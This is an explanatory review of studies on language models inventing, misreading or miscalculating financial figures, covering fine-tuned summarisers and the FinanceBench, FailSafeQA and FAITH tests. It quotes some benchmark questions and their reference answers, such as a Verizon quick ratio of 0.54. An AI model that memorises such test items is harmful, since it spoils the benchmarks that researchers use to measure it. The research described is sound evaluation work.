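Li and Liu sorted unsupported claims into three levels by how hard they are to detect. The first consists of currency amounts, such as "USD 1.3 billion", which a program can find by looking for the currency sign. The second consists of amounts without a currency sign, such as "3.3 billion". The third consists of claims that imply a quantity without stating it, such as "maintained stable debt levels". The program that counted these claims was reliable only for currency amounts. Among cases on which two human annotators agreed, it missed 1 of 88 unsupported currency amounts but nearly half of the unsupported claims at each of the other two levels.

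The table gives the share of summaries that the program flagged for currency amounts with no source.

| Texts to summarise | Number | Base version | Prose version | Calculation version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no amounts | 80 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-K excerpts, no amounts | 40 | 2.5% | 90% | 70% |
| Synthetic, with amounts | 80 | 0% | 58.8% | 95% |
| 10-K excerpts, with amounts | 40 | 35% | 90% | 85% |
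| All | 240 | 5.4% | 82.5% | 90.8% |

The paper's abstract gives 98% for the calculation version, but the detailed results give 218 of 240 summaries, or 90.8%, and no table shows an overall rate of 98%. The abstract's figure may come from earlier findings on a smaller set of examples, which the text mentions. The base version's total is also slightly off, since the counts by category add up to 15 summaries, or 6.3%.

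These slips do not affect the main result, and the base version's true rate is probably close to zero. Of its 15 flagged summaries, 14 came from 10-K excerpts that contained amounts. Li and Liu inspected these and concluded that the program had wrongly flagged figures the model had copied correctly. The same fault could inflate the other versions' rates on those excerpts, but not on the texts without amounts, where there was nothing to copy. For those texts, the base version produced a currency amount in 1 of 120 summaries, the prose version in 116 and the calculation version in 108.

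A firm that tested the prose version only on extraction would have missed the damage and concluded that the training had worked. On a five-point automatic quality score, the prose version rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for extracting key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for extracting risk factors, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. These scores come from only ten examples per task.

### The same figures in unrelated summaries

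Many of the invented amounts were repeated across summaries. The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the prose version's summaries and 80% of the calculation version's, whatever the text was about. The prose version wrote "USD 3.3 billion" in 37% of its summaries. The calculation version rarely used that figure but wrote "USD 1011 million" in half of its summaries. None of these phrases appeared in the base version's output.

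One of the 10-K excerpts, from the chipmaker Nvidia, included the 142% growth in its data-centre revenue over the year but no dollar amounts. The base version's summary kept the 142%. The prose version's summary gave revenue of $1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of $1,038 million. The calculation version also gave revenue of $1.3 billion, with growth of 11%. Nvidia's actual revenue that year was about $130 billion.

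Li and Liu call this "template injection" and suggest that training changed how the model summarizes. The base version condenses the text it receives. The fine-tuned versions produce a standard financial paragraph, with revenue, growth and cash flow in their usual places, and fill in any item the text does not supply. This explanation fits the finding that versions trained differently repeated different amounts, but it remains a plausible guess because the researchers did not trace those amounts to particular training examples.

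Invented figures that a model reuses for unrelated companies are easier to catch than the invented revenues in closed-book tests, because anyone who compares several summaries will see the repetition. A filter for known phrases would still miss many invented figures. Of the 33 summaries from the calculation version that contained none of the listed phrases, 16 had an unsupported currency amount.

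### Ability to calculate and restraint

Li and Liu distinguish the ability to calculate correctly when a task calls for it from what they call numerical discipline, the ability to leave out amounts when the input provides none. The distinction is sound because summarizing a text without amounts calls for no calculation. A cash flow of $1,011 million in such a summary therefore cannot be a miscalculation, and better arithmetic would not have prevented it.

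Their stronger claim is that training in calculation makes invention worse. The overall rate rose from 82.5% to 90.8%, but the table shows that the whole increase came from synthetic texts with amounts. On the 10-K excerpts, 62 of the calculation version's 80 summaries were flagged, compared with 72 of the prose version's. The calculation version also did slightly better on texts without amounts, the ones to which the researchers' own definition of restraint applies.

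The calculation version had also seen three and a half times as many examples as the prose version, so the researchers trained a fourth version as a control to separate the effect of the kind of training from that of the quantity. It was trained on 3,500 prose examples and no calculations. Its rate was 64.6%, against the calculation version's 90.8%, and they concluded that the kind of data was responsible. But the control had a serious fault. On synthetic texts, where the calculation version's increase is found, it repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, which left little room to invent anything. Li and Liu acknowledge that this lowered its score, yet maintain that the 26-point gap to the calculation version is unaffected. That cannot be right, because the gap is measured from the lowered score. The control does make it unlikely that more prose alone raises the rate.

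Two further gaps weaken the claim about calculation. The added training mixed calculations with accounting questions, so their effects cannot be separated. The researchers also did not report how well the version that wrote the summaries could calculate. They instead tested a separate version trained only on calculations, which came within 1% of the right answer on 16 of 50 problems, while the base version solved none.

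### How far the result extends

The experiment shows that fine-tuning on financial examples can remove a model's existing restraint. The change from 1 to 116 of the 120 summaries is far too large to be chance or a fault in the counting program. The fine-tuning took only a single pass through about 1,000 examples on one graphics card.

The fine-tuning experiment does not show how often this happens in practice. Mistral-7B is a small model, and this version dates from 2023. The training examples were synthetic and repetitive, and the calculation examples did not show when to leave a number out. A firm that used varied examples, including summaries of texts without figures, might get a very different result. Li and Liu say that larger models may retain more of their tendency to avoid inventing figures, or may invent figures that fit the company better and are harder to detect.

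There is little evidence from other fine-tuned models. Shah and colleagues included FinMA-7B, a small model that other researchers had fine-tuned for finance, in their revenue test. They dropped it from the analysis because it almost always returned either nothing or a number without a unit. This specialised model also failed at a simple question about company accounts, but it failed in a different way, so the result is little help in understanding invented numbers.

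The 82.5% and 90.8% rates are therefore a poor estimate for a financial product built on a current model. The method is easier to reuse. A firm can take passages from filings, remove the amounts, ask its model for summaries before and after fine-tuning, and count the amounts that appear. Because the passages contain no amounts, a checker does not have to compare each figure with a source.

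## FinanceBench: answering questions from company filings

Most professional users give the model a filing or a way to search for one, which closed-book tests leave out. The best-known test with documents is FinanceBench, which the AI evaluation company Patronus AI released in November 2023. In *FinanceBench*, Islam, Kannappan and colleagues (2023) describe the test as a minimum standard, with questions meant to be clear-cut and straightforward to answer.

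The test has 10,231 questions about 40 companies listed in the United States. The questions are of three types, and each comes with a reference answer, the supporting passage and a page number. The answers come from about 360 filings from 2015 to 2023, three quarters of them 10-Ks.

| Type | Full test | Public sample | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics-generated | 7,983 | 50 | PepsiCo's depreciation and amortisation in 2021 as a percentage of revenue |
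| Domain-relevant | 925 | 50 | Whether the company has paid a dividend in the last year |
| Novel-generated | 1,323 | 50 | Boeing's forecast production rate for 2023 |

For the metrics-generated questions, two annotators copied standard items from the companies' financial statements, and a program turned these items into questions. The simplest questions ask for one number, such as Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022 (reference answer: $63,078 million). Others need a calculation. The PepsiCo question requires dividing the yearly charge for the ageing of assets, found in the cash flow statement, by revenue, found in the income statement. The domain-relevant questions are 25 standard analysts' questions, each asked about 37 companies. Annotators with a background in finance wrote each novel-generated question for a particular company and filing.

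Islam and colleagues made 150 questions and the filings public, and Patronus AI licenses the full set. Metrics-generated questions make up a third of the public sample but 78% of the full set. Systems that had to search for passages usually did worst on these questions, so they would probably score lower on the full set than on the public sample.

### From a filing to an answer

A 10-K can run to 250 pages, and putting all of it into a model's input for every question is slow and expensive. A retrieval pipeline selects a few passages instead. Nguyen, Annunziata and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning*, describe the usual design, which works like this:

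1. Software converts the filing to text and splits it into passages.
2. An embedding model, a neural network that represents meaning as numbers, turns each passage into a long list of numbers. The pipeline stores these lists in an index.
3. When a user asks a question, the embedding model converts it in the same way, and the pipeline fetches the passages whose numbers are most similar.
4. The language model receives the question and the fetched passages, and writes an answer.

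A figure can go wrong at every step. Suppose a user asks for the gross profit of Tarn Kettles in the third quarter of 2025, which was $80 million. If the filing is split just below the table's header, the passage contains the line "Gross profit 80 63" but doesn't show which year each number belongs to, so the model may well choose 63.

The words "in millions" are just as easy to lose, because they usually appear outside the table. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 697 US Treasury bulletins and found that 95% of the lines stating a unit came directly before a table. Splitting the document there leaves the table's numbers without a unit. Nobody will believe that Tarn's gross profit was $80, but a reader who doesn't know the company could easily accept $80,000 or $80 billion for a less familiar item. A structured database doesn't depend on a header, because it stores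 each figure under its company, metric and period.

Searching causes a different problem, because companies reuse their wording from year to year. Two filings may contain the same sentence about gross profit with only the amounts changed. The lists of numbers that represent those sentences for search are then almost identical, and the pipeline may fetch the wrong year. The model then correctly copies a real figure from the wrong document. This kind of misread figure is hard to catch because the source link leads to a page where the number does appear.

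The search can also miss figures that the filing contains under other names. One FinanceBench question concerns Verizon's quick ratio, which compares a company's cash and unpaid customer bills with the debts it must pay within a year. A balance sheet lists these amounts but need not mention a quick ratio. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, an ordinary pipeline did not fetch them, and the model replied that it lacked the information. A system that broke the question into parts and searched for each one found the inputs, in millions of dollars:

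(2,605 + 24,506) / 50,171 = 0.54.

The model in the ordinary pipeline was right to abstain, given what it had received. A model more inclined to guess could have invented a believable ratio, such as 0.7.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in 2023

Islam and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time, on the 150 public questions in five setups. They also tested Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in some of those setups. They marked each answer by hand as correct, wrong or a failure to answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts.

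| What the model had | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Guess rate | Wrong share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (closed-book) | GPT-4 Turbo | 14 | 5 | 131 | 4% | 26% |
| One index for all filings | GPT-4 Turbo | 29 | 20 | 101 | 17% | 41% |
| One index for all filings | Llama 2 | 29 | 104 | 17 | 86% | 78% |
| One index per filing | GPT-4 Turbo | 75 | 17 | 58 | 23% | 18% |
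| One index per filing | Llama 2 | 62 | 81 | 7 | 92% | 57% |
| Whole filing in the input | GPT-4 Turbo | 118 | 26 | 6 | 81% | 18% |
| Whole filing in the input | Claude 2 | 114 | 32 | 4 | 89% | 22% |
| Correct page supplied | GPT-4 Turbo | 128 | 22 | 0 | 100% | 15% |

(The paper prints 126 abstentions for the closed-book setup, but the totals for the row and the column both require 131.)

The paper is best known for the finding that GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval failed on 81% of the questions. That figure comes from the setup with one index for all filings, and it includes both abstentions and wrong answers. Of the 121 failures, 101 were abstentions and 20 were wrong answers, so the system gave false information on 13% of the questions. It was still a poor tool, because 20 of the 49 answers it gave were wrong.

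With the same index, Llama 2 also gave 29 correct answers, the same 81% failure rate, but 104 wrong answers, more than five times as many as GPT-4 Turbo.

Better access to the filings did not reduce the number of wrong answers from GPT-4 Turbo. It gave 5 wrong answers with no document, 20 with a single index for all filings, 17 with an index per filing, 26 with the whole filing and 22 with the correct page. Abstentions fell from 131 with no document to none with the correct page. The added text turned most of these abstentions into correct answers and some into wrong ones. Among the questions it did answer, the share it got wrong fell from 41% with the single index to 15% with the correct page.

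Putting the whole filing in the input produced 43 more correct answers than using a separate index for each filing, but also 9 more wrong ones. The index was therefore better for users whom one wrong answer harms more than five correct answers help.

Islam and colleagues did not sort the wrong answers into invented, misread and miscalculated figures. Most of the 22 errors made with the correct page were probably misreadings, miscalculations or bad judgement, since that page contained the evidence for the answer. The causes are harder to guess in the other setups. The researchers report that many wrong answers across the test looked well justified, sometimes with extensive calculations, which made them harder to catch.

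The order of the input also affected accuracy. GPT-4 Turbo scored 79% when the whole filing came before the question and 25% when the question came first. Claude 2's score fell from 76% to 37% with the same change. Islam and colleagues suspect that the models lost track of the question while processing thousands of words of accounts. These models are now three years old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current products perform.

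### Scores in 2026

By 2026, researchers had largely replaced the single search with an agent that searches repeatedly. *AgenticRAG*, a Microsoft paper by Suresh, Mak and colleagues (May 2026), gave the model tools to search a collection of documents, find words within one document and open up to 1,800 lines of it at a time. The model could take up to 15 turns before it had to answer.

This design addresses several ways the older pipeline gets figures wrong. The search results include titles and file names, which help the model choose between similar passages from different filings. When the model opens a long stretch of the document, it sees the header and the unit along with the table. If it finds Verizon's cash but not its debts, it can search again.

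GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 92% of the 150 questions correctly with these tools, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did about as well. When the researchers supplied the correct page, GPT-5-mini scored 94%, so imperfect searching accounted for only three of its errors. They report 24.24% for ordinary retrieval, but that figure is only roughly comparable. It does not correspond to a whole number of questions out of 150, so it may come from a different sample or scoring method.

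To achieve this improvement, the agent used an average of 115,000 tokens per question, nearly eight times as many as a single search. That is roughly the length of the average filing in the collection, about 117,000 tokens. But the agent also had to find the right filing, which the whole-filing setup of 2023 did not require.

In September 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a much lower score for a stronger model, GPT-5.4. They were studying harnesses, the instructions and tools that surround a model, and used one first built for questions about Treasury bulletins.

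| | Suresh and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
| Filings to search | 84 | 366 |
| Grading | A model, with manual review | A model that sees only the answer and the reference answer |
| Correct, 150 questions | 92% | 73% |

The gap is too large to be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 67% to 79%, which does not overlap with the interval of roughly 87% to 95% for 138 correct answers out of 150. The size of the collection is a more likely cause. The 84 filings that contain the answers cover 32 companies, an average of fewer than three each. The full FinanceBench collection has about nine per company, which gives an agent many more chances to open a filing from the wrong year. GPT-4 Turbo's score in 2023 also fell from 50% to 19% when it had to search all the filings instead of only the right one.

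Grading may account for some of the rest. Islam and colleagues accepted valid answers that differed from the reference answer, and they note that some questions have no single right answer. For example, analysts define the quick ratio in more than one way. A grading model given only "0.54" as the reference answer has no basis for accepting a different ratio that is correct under another definition.

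In the two teams' tests, systems built on models from 2025 and early 2026 answered between about three quarters and nine tenths of these questions correctly, depending on how many filings they had to search. Neither team tested the leading models of late 2026. Their scores also don't distinguish abstentions from wrong answers, and Zhu and colleagues' grader rejects refusals. The guess rate, which can be calculated from the 2023 results, is therefore unknown for the newer systems. For example, GPT-5-mini may have given false answers to the 12 questions it missed, or it may have said that it could not find the figure.

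### What a high score leaves unmeasured

Each FinanceBench question concerns one company and one filing. Islam and colleagues left out comparisons between companies partly because the analysts they interviewed mostly asked about one company at a time, and partly because comparisons are much harder for models. The test would not have covered Bing's table of Gap and Lululemon results. Newer tests are broader. In *BigFinanceBench* (2026), 280 of the 928 questions need more than one source.

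The public questions and their answers have also been online since 2023, so developers may have included them in training data, deliberately or not. Nguyen and colleagues report fine-tuning their embedding and language models on 100 of the public examples. Testing a current model without access to the filings would help show how much it remembers, but Suresh and colleagues' comparison does not include such a test.

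Developers can also fit a system to the questions without retraining it. In one experiment by Zhu and colleagues, an automatic method called Meta-Harness rewrote the agent's harness using 30 of the public questions. The agent's score rose from 81% to 84% on those questions but fell from 77% to 67% on 45 questions that the method had not used. A company that adjusts its product until it does well on the public sample may therefore be making it worse at answering other questions.

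Errors in the reference answers matter more as scores approach 100%. Given the correct page, GPT-5-mini missed nine questions, and a few bad reference answers could account for most of those. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) cites error rates of 5% and 6.5% for two well-known general tests, GSM8K and MMLU. At a 5% error rate, seven or eight of FinanceBench's public answers would be wrong. The true number may be lower, because the FinanceBench team had a senior analyst review the work and discarded the contributions of five annotators over quality. The team judged the remaining answers to be good, though some were contestable.

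Audits of other finance tests have found errors. Two experts who reviewed a sample for *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another. *FinanceReasoning* (2025) describes problems in four public test sets, including questions that nobody could solve with the data given and answers that were mathematically wrong.

Models can help find such mistakes. For *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026), researchers reviewed every model answer that the automatic judge had marked wrong, and corrected the human answer when it was at fault. This is efficient, but it misses errors where the model and the annotator made the same mistake. The paper uses a human baseline of 82.8% accuracy, with only 2.8% of answers hallucinated, and treats this as an upper bound on what analysts achieve under tighter deadlines.

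FinanceBench almost never asks for something the filing doesn't contain, which is its most serious gap for the study of invented figures. The closest it comes is a standard question that doesn't suit the company, such as one about the gross margin of a financial services firm, where the annotator explained why the question didn't apply. Every other question has an answer, and abstaining always counts as a failure. In *Fin-RATE* (2026), the evaluation criteria for comparisons between companies even forbid phrases such as "not disclosed". Such tests reward guessing, as do the general benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined.

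### When the document does not contain the answer

General tests of abstention rarely cover company accounts. *AbstentionBench* (2025) combines existing collections of questions on subjects from medicine to geography, but none of the 16 collections it lists is about finance. In *Expect the Unexpected* (2025), Kamble, Russak and colleagues built FailSafeQA, a test for finance. They work for Writer, which sells language models to businesses, and one of the 24 models they tested was Writer's own Palmyra-Fin.

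FailSafeQA has 220 items, each based on a shortened 10-K from the late 1990s or 2017 and 2018. A Llama model wrote the questions. About 83% ask for information, and the rest ask for a piece of writing, such as a blog post based on the filing. The researchers tested each item in seven versions. A model should answer five of them: the original question, one with spelling mistakes, one with words missing, one in lay language, and the original with simulated scanning errors in the filing.

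In the other two versions, the researchers supplied either a filing unrelated to the question or no filing, as if an upload had failed. In both cases, the model should point out the problem and not attempt an answer. Another model, Qwen2.5-72B, graded all the responses from 1 to 6, and a grade of 4 or more counted as acceptable.

From the grades Kamble and colleagues calculate two scores. Robustness, R, is the share of items for which the model answers all five answerable versions acceptably. Context grounding, G, is the share of acceptable responses in the two versions where the model should decline. They combine the two as

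compliance = (1 + β²) × R × G / (β² × G + R),

with β set to 0.5, which gives more weight to declining than to answering. OpenAI's o3-mini had R = 0.90 and G = 0.59, so its compliance was 1.25 × 0.90 × 0.59 / (0.25 × 0.59 + 0.90), or 0.63.

The table shows the share of acceptable responses for six of the models. The last column is 1 − G, the average rate of failing to decline.

| Model | Original question, right filing | Unrelated filing | No filing | Failed to decline |
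|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3-mini | 98% | 67% | 51% | 41% |
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 95% | 52% | 43% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 51% | 22% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95% | 81% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 95% | 89% | 68% | 21% |
| Palmyra-Fin | 96% | 95% | 66% | 20% |

All six models scored between 94% and 98% on ordinary questions, but the rates at which they failed to decline when they should have differed by a factor of three. A test like FinanceBench would not reveal this difference. o3-mini had the highest score of all 24 models on the answerable versions, yet it failed to decline in 41% of the cases where it should have. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, failed in 41% to 70% of such cases. Most models did worse when given no filing than when given an unrelated one.

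When the filing was missing or unrelated, o3-mini responded acceptably to only 27% of writing tasks, compared with 63% of plain questions. Asking for a finished article about a company's results is therefore riskier than asking for its operating margin. Kamble and colleagues suggest extracting the facts with a plain question before writing the text.

The researchers' choices may explain some of the ranking. They gave more weight to declining to answer, which favours Palmyra-Fin, the strongest model on that measure, and they used a Qwen model to grade a test in which the Qwen models did well. However, the individual scores do not depend on the weighting, and several models from other companies also declined fairly often.

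Kamble and colleagues describe the failures as fabrication, which is too strong. The test requires the model to rely on the filing, so a model that recalled the correct answer from training would also have failed. Many of the answers were not figures. The 41% is therefore not a rate of invented figures. It comes from a model released in early 2025.

FailSafeQA also leaves out the hardest case for a financial user, where the model has the right filing but the company has not disclosed the figure. Tarn's 10-Q does not split sales between shops and the web, but it covers the right company and quarter and contains many numbers from which a model could produce a plausible share. It has fewer signs of a problem than an unrelated filing, so models may fail more often there. Fair questions of this kind also take more work to write than ordinary ones, because the annotator has to check the whole filing.

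## FAITH: recovering hidden figures from annual reports

The FinanceBench team wrote questions and copied out answers by hand, which is slow and leaves mistakes in the reference answers. *FAITH* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of that labour by using sentences in which companies describe the tables in their own annual reports, such as "Revenue rose by 11%." The researchers hide the number in such a sentence and ask a model to restore it from the tables. The original number serves as the reference answer.

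The sentences come from the section of the 10-K in which managers explain the year's results. The model receives that section's tables, the sentence that introduces each table, and the sentences just before and after the one with the missing figure. It also gets a hint about the type of value, because "revenue rose by" could continue with a percentage or an amount of money. The prompt asks for reasoning before the answer and does not include an option to decline.

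### Which figures to hide, and how to score the answers

Zhang and colleagues set three conditions for a hidden figure. It must be unique, meaning only one answer is correct, so they hide only numbers with a unit or a word such as "million". It must be consistent with the tables. If a company's text said $500 thousand where its table said $500 million, a model that read the table correctly would be marked wrong. The researchers rely on companies to prepare their 10-Ks carefully enough to avoid such errors. The figure must also be answerable from the material the model receives. A sentence about revenue growth qualifies only if that material includes the revenue for both years.

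The scoring has to accept different ways of writing the same number. A program converts the hidden figure and the model's answer to plain numbers, takes the last non-zero digit of each as its precision, and rounds both to the coarser one. "$1,230 million" therefore matches "$1.23 billion", and "$24 million" matches "$24.3 million". Units such as dollars or per cent must match too.

As written, the rule is too lenient with round numbers. Tarn's revenue rose by 11.1%, but a model that divides by the wrong year's revenue gets 10%. The last non-zero digit of 10 is in the tens place, so the program rounds 11.1 to 10 and accepts the wrong answer. Such cases are probably uncommon, but they make the published accuracy slightly too high.

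### Four kinds of hidden figure

The researchers sort the hidden figures by how much work it takes to restore them. For a lookup, the answer is in a single table cell. The project's web page, *FAITH Hallucination Benchmark* (2025), gives the example of a sentence about total reserves whose hidden figure is 55.5 million barrels of oil equivalent.

A comparison uses one metric in two periods or categories. If the hidden figure is Tarn's revenue growth, the model must find two numbers in the same row and calculate the change. A two-variable calculation combines different metrics from the tables. For example, Tarn's gross margin of 40% is its gross profit divided by its revenue.

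Multi-variable calculations need at least three metrics or a sequence of steps. The paper's example concerns a property fund that acquired a 90% interest in a venture, which then bought a shopping centre called Mohawk Commons for $62.1 million. The hidden figure is the $20.2 million that the fund paid for its interest. It paid far less than 90% of the price because a mortgage covered much of the purchase. The sentence does not mention the mortgage, but a table gives the reporting company's share of the debt as $7.2 million and its ownership share as 18.1%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out the rest, in millions of dollars:

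- total mortgage: 7.2 / 0.181 = 39.7
- price not covered by the mortgage: 62.1 − 39.7 = 22.4
- the fund's 90% share: 22.4 × 0.9 = 20.2

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and answered $55.9 million, which is 90% of the purchase price.

Gemini reached the accepted answer partly by luck. It divided 7.2 by 0.181 and got 39.7 instead of 39.8. The correct quotient leads to $20.1 million, which the scoring program would reject. The inputs are also rounded, so they only show that the fund paid between about $19.7 million and $20.5 million, and the question has no unique answer at the precision the scoring requires.

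### The pilot

To test whether models could identify the answerable figures, the researchers first had financial experts classify 1,124 figures from the reports of nine companies. At least two experts examined each figure, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements. The experts judged 300 figures answerable and 824 unanswerable. The researchers then gave the same task to GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

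| Verdict of the three models | Figures | Experts said answerable | Experts said unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| All said answerable | 287 | 276 | 11 |
| Two of three said answerable | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| One of three said answerable | 175 | 11 | 164 |
| None said answerable | 627 | 1 | 626 |

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues kept a figure only if all three models classified it as answerable. This gave them 2,406 figures from the 2024 filings of 453 large American companies, far more than the experts could have labelled in the same time.

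The filter is good, but its mistakes matter when scores are high. In the pilot, 11 of the 287 figures that passed it (3.8%) were unanswerable. At that rate, about 90 of the 2,406 figures in the main test would have no answer in the tables. Claude Sonnet 4 got 4.4% of the main test wrong, so unanswerable figures could account for much of its error. The filter also removed 24 of the 300 figures that the experts considered answerable, probably the harder ones. And since the three models that chose the figures also took the test, the selection may favour them.

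### Results by model and kind

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 models. The table gives the results for seven of them, and its second row shows the number of hidden figures of each kind. Experts classified the figures in the pilot. In the main test, each figure got the label most common among the models that restored it correctly.

| Model | All | Lookup | Comparison | Two-variable | Multi-variable | Multi-variable, pilot |
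|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of figures | 2,406 | 1,606 | 635 | 135 | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.6% | 97.0% | 82.6% | 94.1% | 8 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.8% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 9 of 10 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.2% | 91.1% | 90.4% | 77.8% | 3 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 88.2% | 89.7% | 89.0% | 80.7% | 7 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.5% | 47.8% | 49.9% | 43.7% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 8 |
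| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.0% | 34.7% | 40.9% | 53.3% | 1 of 10 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2% | 16.3% | 12.8% | 17.0% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 8 |

(Claude's scores do not fit together. The four kinds imply about 92% overall, and its score for comparisons would have to be about 96% to produce the printed total.)

The paper reports that the best models failed on 10% to 20% of the most complex calculations, based on only ten figures, of which Gemini missed one and Claude two. With so few, Gemini's true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. Both models did worse in the pilot, and across the two sets Gemini recovered 15 of 18 figures and Claude 11. The evidence for the open models' low scores is stronger, because models such as Llama 3.3 70B also failed on most of the 1,606 lookups.

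*FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026) misreports these results. It states that FAITH's top models fell from 95.6% on simple lookups to nearly zero on multi-variable calculations. The 95.6% is Claude's overall score, and Claude recovered eight of the ten multi-variable figures in the same test. Only weaker models scored near zero on these.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that complexity affects reliability most. The pilot supports this. GPT-4.1, for example, restored 94% of lookups, 88% of comparisons and 73% of two-variable figures. The main test is less clear, because Gemini and Llama 3.3 70B did better on two-variable figures than on lookups, possibly because many two-variable figures are ratios, which a model can write as a percentage regardless of whether the table is in thousands or millions. The labelling may also matter, because a figure that no model restored has no label. This would explain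 why the four kinds add up to 2,386 instead of 2,406.

### Invented, misread or miscalculated

FAITH calls every wrong restoration an "intrinsic hallucination", meaning an output inconsistent with the model's input. The term covers several kinds of mistake, some of them minor. Gemini wrote the right number for 97.8% of the figures, more than Claude, but lost points over units such as a dollar or percentage sign. Its number was correct in nearly three quarters of the answers marked wrong.

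The errors that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail are not inventions either. Some models found the right number but misread it, writing "$150" for "$150 million". Correcting this mistake would raise Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 37% to 58%, so it accounts for about a third of that model's errors. The $55.9 million figure for Mohawk Commons is a miscalculation, because the price and the 90% are both correct but the formula leaves out the mortgage. The paper also attributes low scores on multi-variable figures to "fabrication of outputs", but scores can't establish this because a wrong formula and an invented number both count as errors.

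Each model had to name the tables and metrics it used, so a reviewer could sort the errors by checking whether each wrong number appears in the tables and then redoing the model's calculation. If neither accounts for the number, it is probably invented. This method would miss some inventions because the tables, 19 on average, contain so many numbers that an invented one will sometimes match by chance.

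*FinChain* (2025), a test of step-by-step financial calculations, does have an error category for content that the input does not support. Most of GPT-5-mini's remaining errors were in arithmetic or in using financial concepts. Finance-Qwen, a weaker model, made many kinds of errors, including giving unsupported information.

FAITH was also unlikely to elicit many invented figures, because it tests models only on figures that the tables contain or imply. The 824 figures that the experts rejected, and that Zhang and colleagues discarded, would make a better test of invention. Some were noise, such as phone numbers, but a model that filled in any of the others could only be guessing or remembering. A researcher could give models the sentences with those other figures hidden, let them decline to answer, and calculate how often they guess.

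### Writing the calculation as a program

Miscalculated figures have an obvious remedy, which is to have the model write down the calculation and let ordinary software carry it out. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FinQA*, built a large test around this idea. Eleven finance professionals wrote 8,281 questions about pages from the earnings reports of large American companies, and a short program to answer each one. The programs use ten operations, such as add, divide and the average of a table row. Tarn's revenue growth would be

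subtract(200, 180), divide(#0, 180)

where #0 stands for the result of the first step, 20. The software returns 0.111.

Language models of the time needed the programs. One version of the researchers' system that wrote answers directly got 0.3% right, while the best version that wrote programs got 61%. Financial experts got 91%, and untrained people recruited online got 51%.

The remaining errors were in the programs. One question asked what percentage of a $1.4 billion credit facility a $945.5 million revolving facility made up. The correct program converts 1.4 billion to 1,400 million and divides 945.5 by 1,400, which gives 67.5%. The model's program divided 945.5 by 1,000, and the software correctly computed the result as 94.6%.

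A wrong program can also produce the right answer. Another question was how much the total value of certain employee shares had changed. The model calculated the change in the number of shares, from 762 to 713, and left out their value. The result, −6.4%, was still correct because the value per share was $42 in both years. Chen and colleagues therefore scored the programs as well as the answers.

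One member of the FinQA team, Wenhu Chen, later helped to develop a more flexible version of the method. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, asked general models to write their reasoning in Python, a common programming language, with descriptive names for the numbers. For Tarn's growth rate, the model would write something like this:

```
revenue_2025 = 200
revenue_2024 = 180
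increase = revenue_2025 - revenue_2024
growth = increase / revenue_2024
```

A Python interpreter then runs the lines and returns 0.1111. The alternative, chain-of-thought prompting, has the model write its reasoning in words and do the arithmetic itself, token by token.

Code helped most where the numbers were large. It raised the accuracy of Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, from 40% to 65% on FinQA and from 61% to 69% on TAT-QA, a similar test by another team. GPT-4 improved from 58% to 74% on FinQA, although Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025), in *Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*, got only 69% with the same model and method. When the researchers replaced the descriptive names with single letters, Codex's accuracy on FinQA fell by three percentage points.

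The interpreter has no means of checking the inputs. If the model takes 117 from the row below, which is Tarn's cost of goods sold, as the revenue for 2024, the program reports growth of 70.9% without any error message. Chen, Ma and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers on TAT-QA and found that 47% had wrong input values, 33% had wrong logic and 15% had both. (They judged the other 5% to be correct after all.)

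### What code fixes and what it leaves

Later studies broadly confirm this. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026) sorted the errors that two systems made on FinQA. The basic system did its own arithmetic, while the other wrote code and also had an improved search. The numbers marked "about" in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

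| Kind of error | Basic system | With code and improved search |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 208 | 25 |
| Extracting figures from the document | about 120 | about 79 |
| Evidence spread over several tables or documents | 76 | 77 |
| All errors, including other kinds | about 536 | about 266 |

Using code removed 88% of the arithmetic errors, which accounted for two thirds of the total improvement. The number of errors involving scattered evidence did not fall, so their share of the total rose from 14% to 29%. Better search reduced extraction errors by a third. A firm whose model already uses code for arithmetic should therefore expect a larger gain from better access to documents than from further work on arithmetic.

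*FinMMDocR* (2025) tests models on financial documents that include images. In a sample of 100 errors, problems in understanding the document were also the most common kind, and only 5 errors were purely arithmetic.

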